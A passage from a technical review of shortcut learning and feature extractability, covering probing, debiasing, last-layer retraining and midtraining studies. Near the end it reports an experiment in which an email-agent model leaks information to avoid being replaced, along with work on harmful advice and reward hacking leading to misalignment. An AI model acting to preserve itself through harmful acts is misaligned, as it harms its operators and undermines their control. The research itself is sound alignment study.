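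On average, the shortcut label was more available in every case, though the Waterbirds result with cross-entropy loss is too noisy to show much. In the patched digits, availability also rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, which fits Hermann and colleagues' results on area.

The experiment has weaknesses as a test of forecasting. The color of the digits was more available than the true label, but the trained network mostly ignored color. It scored about 92% on test images where color gives no information, and it relied more on color than on the digit only early in training. The counterexamples, which made up 5% of the training data, were evidently enough to correct this.

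The other weakness is that Lim and colleagues constructed the shortcut labels for the photographs from the trained networks' behavior. In Waterbirds, the network correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, and it misclassified 24% of landbirds on water as waterbirds. The shortcut label gives each group the answer that most of its images received, so it differs from the truth only for waterbirds on land, where the network was almost evenly split. The network's test answers therefore agreed with the shortcut label 83% of the time and with the truth 82%. For CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The measure favors the right label, but the two labels are nearly the same, and nobody chose between them in advance.

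Lim and colleagues report that availability rises when the shortcut agrees with the true label more often. This follows from their formula for the eigenvalue, since a stronger correlation puts more examples into the shortcut's clusters. The measure therefore mixes ease with reliability, two properties that Hermann and colleagues had taken care to separate.

Availability can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on Waterbirds images, with the birds shrunk by 40%, first learned to call every bird a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images, and then learned to use the background. A label based only on the background was less available than the true label throughout, yet the network's final answers were closer to the background label. The true label was more available because it resembles "always landbird" more than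 the background label does.

### Several perfect cues at once

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied networks with more than two cues to choose from. They generated images of simple objects in which color, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, with three classes for each cue. They then tested the networks on all combinations of the cues and scored the answers against each cue. A network that uses only color scores 100% for color and 33.3% for each of the others.

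A plain fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each trained ten times from different random weights, all relied mainly on color, with scores close to 100%. The ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When color varied freely and so no longer predicted the label, scale became the main cue.

To measure difficulty, they trained ResNet-20 models of different widths on each cue's labels separately and recorded the smallest model that got at least 99% of the training images right.

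| Cue, in order of preference | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

Ranking the four cues by how small a network can be and still learn each one from scratch gives the same order as ranking them by preference. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The measure also uses each cue's labels alone and not the network trained on all of them, as a forecast must. This kind of ease differs from the ease a probe measures, because the cue is learned from scratch. Scimeca and colleagues relate it to neural networks' general tendency towards simple functions.

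They also started some networks from weights that already relied on scale, shape or orientation, disturbed the weights, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. The greater the disturbance, the more the networks came to rely on color. Networks that had started with color returned to it even after large disturbances. The preferences were easier or harder to change in roughly the same order.

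On photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label perfectly, all three network designs relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks must also have used an unlabeled feature. The paper gives no parameter counts for these cues, so the results show a stable preference but do not test whether parameter counts could have predicted it.

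### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks so far were small and started from random weights. Pretraining can reverse which cue a network relies on. Lim and colleagues found this with pictures of dogs and cats in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on color, and the shortcut label (color) was more available than the true label (species). When the same network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available throughout, and the network mostly relied on it. Availability changed along with the network's behavior, which supports it as a measure. But a ranking of cues from an untrained network does not carry over to a pretrained one.

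Ease of readout can differ greatly between a pretrained network and a random one. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, with a copy that has random weights. Linear probes for the positions of people and animals in a scene explained 88% of the variation in position on the pretrained model, but 41% for people and 17% for animals on the random copy. A forecast based on the random network would therefore greatly overestimate how hard it is to extract the positions of small foreground objects from the pretrained model.

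Pretraining can also make a feature easy to read because the network relies on it. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 directions from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They treated each direction as a feature z and measured how early in the network a linear probe could read it, using the usable information described earlier:

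$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the representation at layer ℓ, so a feature that a probe can read at every layer has low complexity. Features that detect grass and sky were simple, while those that detect ears and curves were complex. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones mattered less to the network's decisions.

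That agrees with the idea that networks prefer easy features, but Fel and colleagues also found that features important to the model's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on. Part of the link between ease and importance may exist because training makes important features easier to read. So a link found in a trained model is weaker evidence than it seems that ease can predict which features a model will come to use.

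The study with the largest range of pretrained models is *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026). They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 image and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They trained one classifier on the frozen representations of each of six pretrained networks, including DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions. They trained a seventh on the raw pixels. The table gives averages over all seven classifiers. Its second column shows how much information the texture carries about the class, calculated with their formula.

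| Texture matches class in training | Information (bits) | Accuracy when texture matches | Accuracy on conflict images | Conflict images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

When the texture was perfectly predictive, the classifiers mostly used it, so pretraining did not prevent the shortcut. When a quarter of the training images contradicted the texture, the classifiers followed the object more often than the texture. They also relied on the texture more when the overlay was stronger, as Hermann and colleagues' work would predict. With a perfectly predictive texture, they followed it on 60.3% of conflict images with a faint overlay and 90.3% with a strong one.

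Park and colleagues also say that ease of readout predicted behavior across models. In a similar experiment on digits, texture was easy to read from every representation, but a probe could read shape better from some than from others. Classifiers did better on conflict images when shape was easier to read. However, this held for training sets in which texture and class rarely matched. Texture was of little use there, so classifiers would be expected to recognize digits better when they could read shape better. When texture matched class perfectly, accuracy on conflict images averaged 0.5%, which leaves almost no differences to predict.

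These tests trained only a classifier on top of each pretrained model. Park and colleagues trained whole networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 images. Networks that first trained on images with uninformative textures got 30.5% of conflict images right and followed the texture on 6.8%. After one pass through training images with a highly predictive texture, they got 4.7% right and followed the texture on 82.7%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture on every conflict image.

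This seems to contradict the result on dogs and cats, where pretraining had a lasting effect. One plausible reason is that ImageNet had taught the network to tell dogs from cats, while Park and colleagues' first stage taught the networks to recognize objects only poorly. Another is that the cat and dog pictures included counterexamples. If the first reason is right, whether the target became easy to read matters more than whether a cue was unreliable during pretraining.

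A probe on the final layer may also miss part of what happens when fine-tuning changes all the weights. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) looked for the layer responsible for a shortcut in networks fine-tuned on biased versions of CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and CelebA. No single layer was fully responsible, and the shortcut seemed to depend on how the layers interact.

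## Why can a feature be easy to read out and still go unused?

In most experiments so far, models relied more on the feature that was easier to read out. But researchers have also found features that a probe reads easily from a model whose outputs hardly depend on them, and others that a model's answers follow in the wrong direction. Some of this evidence counts only against probe accuracy as a sign of use. Some counts against description length, depending on when and how it is measured, and the cases that are hardest to explain raise doubts about extractability itself.

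### Properties that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI pairs in which one grammatical property never varied. In one version, every premise and hypothesis was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% on an encoder trained on the same number of ordinary pairs (guessing would score 50%). Across four types of encoder and three properties, the two scores always differed by less than three points.

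Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%, but it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also used a toy task in which the label depended only on the first letters of two strings, and they added the letter c to a random half of the strings. The c didn't help predict the label, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations performed the task equally well and encoded the c less.

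None of this contradicts Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, because tense predicted nothing in these training sets.

Deleting a property tests more directly whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last-layer vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's own word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT got 94% of the words right, because in this version its input included the word to be predicted.

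| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
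| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find phrase boundaries, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is masked. When it was masked, as in BERT's pretraining, deleting information about where phrases end lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions.

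They also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but this result is fragile because it rests on only six properties. The damage rose with the number of directions removed, without exception, and for grammatical relations the random control did nearly as much harm as the real deletion. Counting only the damage beyond the control gives a correlation of about 0.6. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than the correlation that a property can be readable but unused.

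### Debiasing made the shortcut easier to read

Both of those studies measured accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, instead measured description length with the online code and found that the relation between extractability and reliance can reverse.

They fine-tuned BERT with methods that discourage a known shortcut. A weak model learns the shortcut first or alongside the main model, and the main model's training then discounts the examples that the weak model gets right. In one of these methods, debiased focal loss, the loss is

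$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the discount.

They then froze each model and trained a linear probe to detect whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The probing set had 18,542 MultiNLI pairs, half with full overlap, so the uniform code takes 18.5 kilobits. The code lengths below are the uniform code length divided by the reported compression. The last column shows accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs that are not entailed.

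| BERT model | Compression | Online code (kilobits) | Probe accuracy | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 13.2 | 59.7% | |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 9.8 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 5.8 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts (small weak model) | 3.6 | 5.2 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 4.0 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss (small weak model) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

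All eight debiased versions did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and overlap was easier to read from them than from the ordinary model. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also made overlap easier to read. The pattern was similar for negation words in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where compression was 1.64 in the pretrained model, 2.97 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.00 and 3.31 after debiasing.

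The correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in one (−0.26, for negation in MultiNLI). Each correlation rests on only six to eight models. Even in one of the positive cases, overlap in SNLI (an older dataset of the same kind as MultiNLI), two methods made BERT more robust although overlap became slightly harder to read out than after ordinary fine-tuning.

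The loss function may explain this. Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on every full-overlap pair and gives each of the other two labels 0.05, and γ is 2. An entailed pair then has a weight of 0.01, and a pair that is not entailed has a weight of 0.90. MultiNLI's 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule count as about 22 pairs, while the 261 that contradict it count as about 236. With these weights, overlap is evidence against "entailment", so detecting it still helps the main model during training. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation.

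Their result is evidence against treating a short code in a trained model as a sign that the model relies on the feature. In Orgad and colleagues' coreference experiments, models were more biased when gender was easier to read from them, whereas here the less biased models had the shorter codes. The relation evidently depends on how the trainer reduced the bias.

A forecast made before training is less vulnerable to this problem. All the models in the table except the random one started from the same pretrained BERT, so probing that BERT gives the same description length for overlap whatever loss function the trainer chooses. The loss function changed how strongly the training data penalized the overlap rule, which is the other factor in Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. A forecaster who counts the s-only examples but ignores how the loss weights them would expect all these models to rely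 on overlap equally, and would be badly wrong about the debiased ones.

### A frozen probe describes the model before it changes

The table also shows that fine-tuning changes how easily features can be read out, which complicates forecasts. Sending the overlap labels took 9.8 kilobits with the frozen pretrained BERT and 5.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, so overlap became much easier to read. Eight of nine grammatical properties became harder to read. For tense, compression fell from 3.05 to 2.38. A ratio of description lengths measured on the frozen model could therefore be far from the ratio at the end of training.

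Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain one way this movement happens. They compared fine-tuning a whole image model with training only a linear classifier on top of it. On ten pairs of datasets, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on images like those in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different source (59% against 66%).

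Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has produced a single feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature already equals the correct output. The final layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. If fine-tuning adjusts only $v$, then $v$ settles at 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. If fine-tuning adjusts all three numbers by gradient descent in tiny steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both grow until their product is 1, at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The model now outputs $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, so it fits the training data perfectly but its response to $x_2$ is 21% too weak.

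Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens more generally in two-layer linear networks. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs cover, and the final layer then fits the changed features and not the unchanged ones. Similarly, the features of real image models changed more for images like the training ones than for images from elsewhere. If the final layer v starts at the value linear probing finds, fine-tuning has almost nothing left to correct. Training the classifier first and then the whole model changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and beat it by 10 points on images from a different source. How far the features move therefore depends on the starting classifier, which does not affect a frozen probe's score.

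Later work supports Kumar and colleagues' mechanism more than their ranking of fine-tuning methods. *FACT* (2026), a method for choosing which examples to fine-tune on, uses the same derivation but acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains, training only the last layer gave the lowest robustness to shifted images (61%) and full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%). Kumar and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker or the new images resemble the training ones.

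For a forecaster, the fact that the features change at all during fine-tuning matters more than the disagreement. Lovering and colleagues' unfrozen runs avoid part of the problem, but the features may change differently when both predict the label than when the model trains on one at a time.

### Repairing the last layer

In one image-classification experiment, a network could detect the target feature but mostly did not use it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each model on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

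| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the model trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds once the background was removed. Since the model had already learned the features of the birds, Kirichenko and colleagues discarded its final layer, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. The new layer is in effect a linear probe trained on data that include conflict examples. The last dataset in the next table, CivilComments, is used to test whether a model can classify online comments as toxic or not.

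| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

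The repair works only if training has left the target feature in the network. ImageNet contains many birds, so pretraining may account for the result on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A linear probe could still tell the bottom pictures apart when they were harder digits or items of clothing, but not reliably when they were cars and trucks. The failure on cars and trucks fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can suppress a feature that competes with an easier one.

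Retraining the last layer has limits on large models too. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 21% of images by shape instead of texture. Retraining only the last layer on images whose original texture had been replaced raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81%.

Several later studies agree that much of the problem lies in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that many methods for improving the worst group mainly produce a better last layer and leave feature quality about the same, while architecture and pretraining affect that quality strongly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for improving the worst group. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried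 the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious features.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer had seemed to work even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. Retraining gave no improvement when the retraining data really had the same mix of groups as the original set, and the benefit came mainly from better balance. So when a network can read both features, the mix of groups in the data used to train the last layer largely determines how much weight each feature gets.

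This gives forecasters a reason to distrust absolute readout scores. In the Waterbirds models, the bird was about equally recognizable whether worst-group accuracy was 92% or 38%. But Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure description length for the bird and the background, and the background may well have been easier to extract. Relative extractability could therefore still predict which feature gets more weight.

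### When the answers reverse the cue

Extractability makes it harder to explain why a model would give a readable feature the wrong sign, since no ratio of description lengths predicts that. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this in language models that judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. The study compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further as assistants on example dialogues and, in most cases, on preferences between answers.

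Laubrock measured how much more probable the model rated the answer "AI" than "human" for each text, and trained linear probes on the model's internal states. The table gives the results as the chance that a judge rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so 50% is guessing.

| Judge | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, median over models | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
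| Word-frequency classifier | 89% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B's answers, pretrained | 40% | 49% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B's answers, post-trained | 28% | 52% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B's answers, pretrained | 32% | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B's answers, post-trained | 29% | 24% | 49% |

A general preference for answering "human" cannot explain scores below 50%, because it would shift the ratings of all texts equally. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons between a pretrained model and its final version.

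Laubrock described each chat message by 34 properties, such as word length and the number of nouns, to find out which of them the models' answers followed. An index compares what these properties predict about the true author with what they predict about the model's answer, and ranges from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact opposition. It was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3 after post-training, and −0.57 for Apertus after supervised fine-tuning. These models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Post-training did not always cause the negative score, since pretrained Qwen3 already scored −0.53, and OLMo 2 scored +0.37 after post-training.

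The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a probe learns from labeled examples from the same collection and the model gets none. The cues also differ between kinds of text, since a probe trained on newspaper articles also rated the chat messages the wrong way round. With 16 labeled examples in the prompt, the models' answers on chat messages improved reliably in 8 of 11 cases, but post-trained models still did worse than their pretrained versions in all five comparisons.

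Probes on the pretrained OLMo 2 and Apertus models perfectly distinguished true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", from false ones. However, OLMo 2's answers depended only weakly on this information, and Apertus rated false negated statements as truer than true ones. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers.

Laubrock also tested how well probes from one version of a model work on the other. In the authorship task, probes on the words of the text lost almost no performance, although many scored too close to the maximum for a loss to show. Probes on the final position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, performed much worse in the upper layers. A frozen probe may therefore become unreliable in one part of the prompt but still work in another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports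 that probes similarly keep working on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs.

The last experiment in the study comes closest to a forecast. Laubrock fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI. On the newspaper articles, the model then rated an AI text as more AI-like than a human one 94% of the time, compared with 48% after training on the conversations alone. On the chat messages, the rate fell from 51% to 34%.

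Before fine-tuning, a probe fitted to news texts in the pretrained model already rated the chat messages the wrong way round. Its scores for the 300 messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned models' answers, compared with 0.04 for models fine-tuned on random labels. Classifiers based only on words or letter sequences reached 0.32 and 0.43. Using only the pretrained model, the probe thus predicted many of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. But the evidence comes from one model and three training runs, and Laubrock designed the test already knowing that the chat judgments had reversed.

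## Does changing how extractable a feature is change what the model learns?

Lovering and colleagues did not show that ease of extraction causes reliance, since something in pretraining could produce both. To test for causation, a researcher would make one feature easier to extract from a pretrained model, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the same fine-tuning to see whether reliance changes.

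No published experiment seems to do all of this. Several research groups have changed a model's pretraining and then fine-tuned on identical data, but they either did not measure extractability or measured it for other features.

### More pretraining

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and kept three models for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

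The Mixed Signals Generalization Set is a collection of 20 ambiguous training sets for testing which features these models prefer. Each one pairs a target linguistic feature with a spurious surface feature.

| Kind | Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Main verb in the "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Linguistic | Adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
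| Linguistic | Irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Surface | First word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
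| Surface | Title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | More than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |

The test sentences are half t-only and half s-only, and they come from templates that the training data do not use. The preference score, which Warstadt and colleagues call the linguistic bias score, is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. If the model accepts a share a of the t-only sentences and a share b of the s-only ones, the score is

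$$\text{LBS} = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{(a+b)(2-a-b)}}$$

A model that follows only the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that follows only the surface feature scores −1. A model that requires both features, or accepts either one, gives every test sentence the same answer and scores 0 by convention, the same score as guessing.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Nearly all could, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned adjectives and the control construction poorly. They left the runs that failed this check out of the main analysis.

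On the ambiguous sets, the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface feature. RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic feature, but it still used the surface one much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with correctly labeled conflict examples. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples to follow the linguistic feature.

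| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict examples at which the linguistic feature begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Around 0% |

These conflict examples include t-only as well as s-only sentences, so they also count against a rule that requires both features.

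The results differed a lot between surface features. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even without conflict examples, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic feature. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed the linguistic feature when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early and learn to prefer them much later. This delay is weaker evidence against the extractability hypothesis than it seems, because they checked whether the features were available by measuring accuracy after fine-tuning on one feature, a measure that had no predictive power in Lovering and colleagues' experiments.

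Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, came closer to the right measurement. They computed online codes for ten labeling tasks, such as parts of speech and semantic roles, on the same 12 models and RoBERTa-base. Most of the fall in description length came within the first 100 million words, and even sooner for syntactic features. On some tasks, the part of the code that describes the probe kept shrinking, which would mean the features were still becoming more accessible, but Zhang and colleagues found this trend too inconsistent to draw a conclusion. Extractability had therefore nearly stopped improving when the preference for linguistic features had barely begun to form.

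This is the strongest evidence here that something other than the target's extractability determines what a model learns. But the ten tasks are not the features in the Mixed Signals set, and the study has no code lengths for surface features such as title case. If those features became harder to extract, relative extractability could keep rising after the target's description length had settled. In Lovering and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, the forecast depended almost entirely on the spurious feature. The Mixed Signals set already has the labels needed to check this, in a separate training set for each of its nine features.

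The models also differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa-base was pretrained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books, and some of the models with little pretraining were smaller.

### Different reasons for the same preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed what a model reads instead of how much it reads. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model reads synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

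Li and colleagues used fine-tuning chats in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no values beyond cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explains the preferences by affordability and another that explains them by pro-America values. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each spec, then gave both copies the same cheese fine-tuning.

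To see which value each model had learned, Li and colleagues asked about topics that the cheese chats do not cover. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transportation and fashion. The model trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues also trained copies on the documents and general instructions but not on the cheese chats. These copies showed the values less than the models trained on both the documents and the chats, so the documents alone do not explain the whole effect. The results are averages over four training seeds.

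Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents about American values may make a model more pro-American whatever happens next, or they may change what the model learns from the cheese chats. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the second effect is

$$\big[T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{no documents, cheese})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents, no cheese}) - T(\text{no documents, no cheese})\big]$$

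A positive number means that the documents raise the value more when cheese fine-tuning follows. The brackets in the table hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 [−0.083, 0.003] | 0.160 [0.110, 0.210] |
| Gemma | 0.115 [0.069, 0.162] | 0.043 [0.004, 0.081] |
| OLMo | −0.008 [−0.056, 0.039] | 0.092 [0.049, 0.136] |
| Qwen | −0.025 [−0.068, 0.018] | 0.020 [−0.029, 0.069] |
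| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 [0.139, 0.260] | 0.010 [−0.032, 0.052] |
| Granite | 0.084 [0.039, 0.129] | 0.062 [0.019, 0.106] |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one of them barely. For Llama, the kind of model Li and colleagues used, the America effect is the largest of the six and the affordability effect is missing. A positive number doesn't mean the cheese chats strengthened the value. OLMo was more pro-American after the documents alone than after the documents and the cheese chats, so the chats must have lowered the score by less in the copy that had read the documents. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They used one seed per model and had to rebuild some of the data and scoring code, which may explain part of the disagreement.

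Baines and colleagues steered the model much more strongly in their own main experiment. The model plays a clerk who assigns trading crews to voyages, either by lowest price or by the rules of an invented charter that never mentions price. They first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow one of the two principles. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 assignments for which both principles pick the same crew. When the two principles called for different crews, the copy trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

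Then they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favor the other principle. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in one copy, and profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other. It makes sense that so few examples had a large effect, because only one of the principles now fits all the training data. The documents seem to work mainly as a tiebreaker between rules that fit the data equally well.

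Documents can also reduce the effect of conflicting data without cancelling it. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this with a harmful act such as leaking information. Qwen2.5-32B committed such an act in 68% of cases. After fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning that follows the spec, the rate was 48%, and with midtraining added it was 5%. Baines and colleagues got similar figures, then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that oppose the spec. With 2% replaced, the rate was 31% with midtraining and 65% without it. With 20% replaced, the midtrained model's rate was back up to 67%.

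Whether documents can steer what a model learns has also depended on the model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice written in a distinctive style, such as German or Shakespearean prose. They wanted the style, but not the harmfulness, to carry over to other conversations. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special token that marks a context in which AIs behave unsafely. They then put this token in the system prompt during fine-tuning and left it out during testing. The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents, and it still picked up the styles. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

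*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior. This did not prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned after it later learned to reward hack.

### What measuring extractability would add

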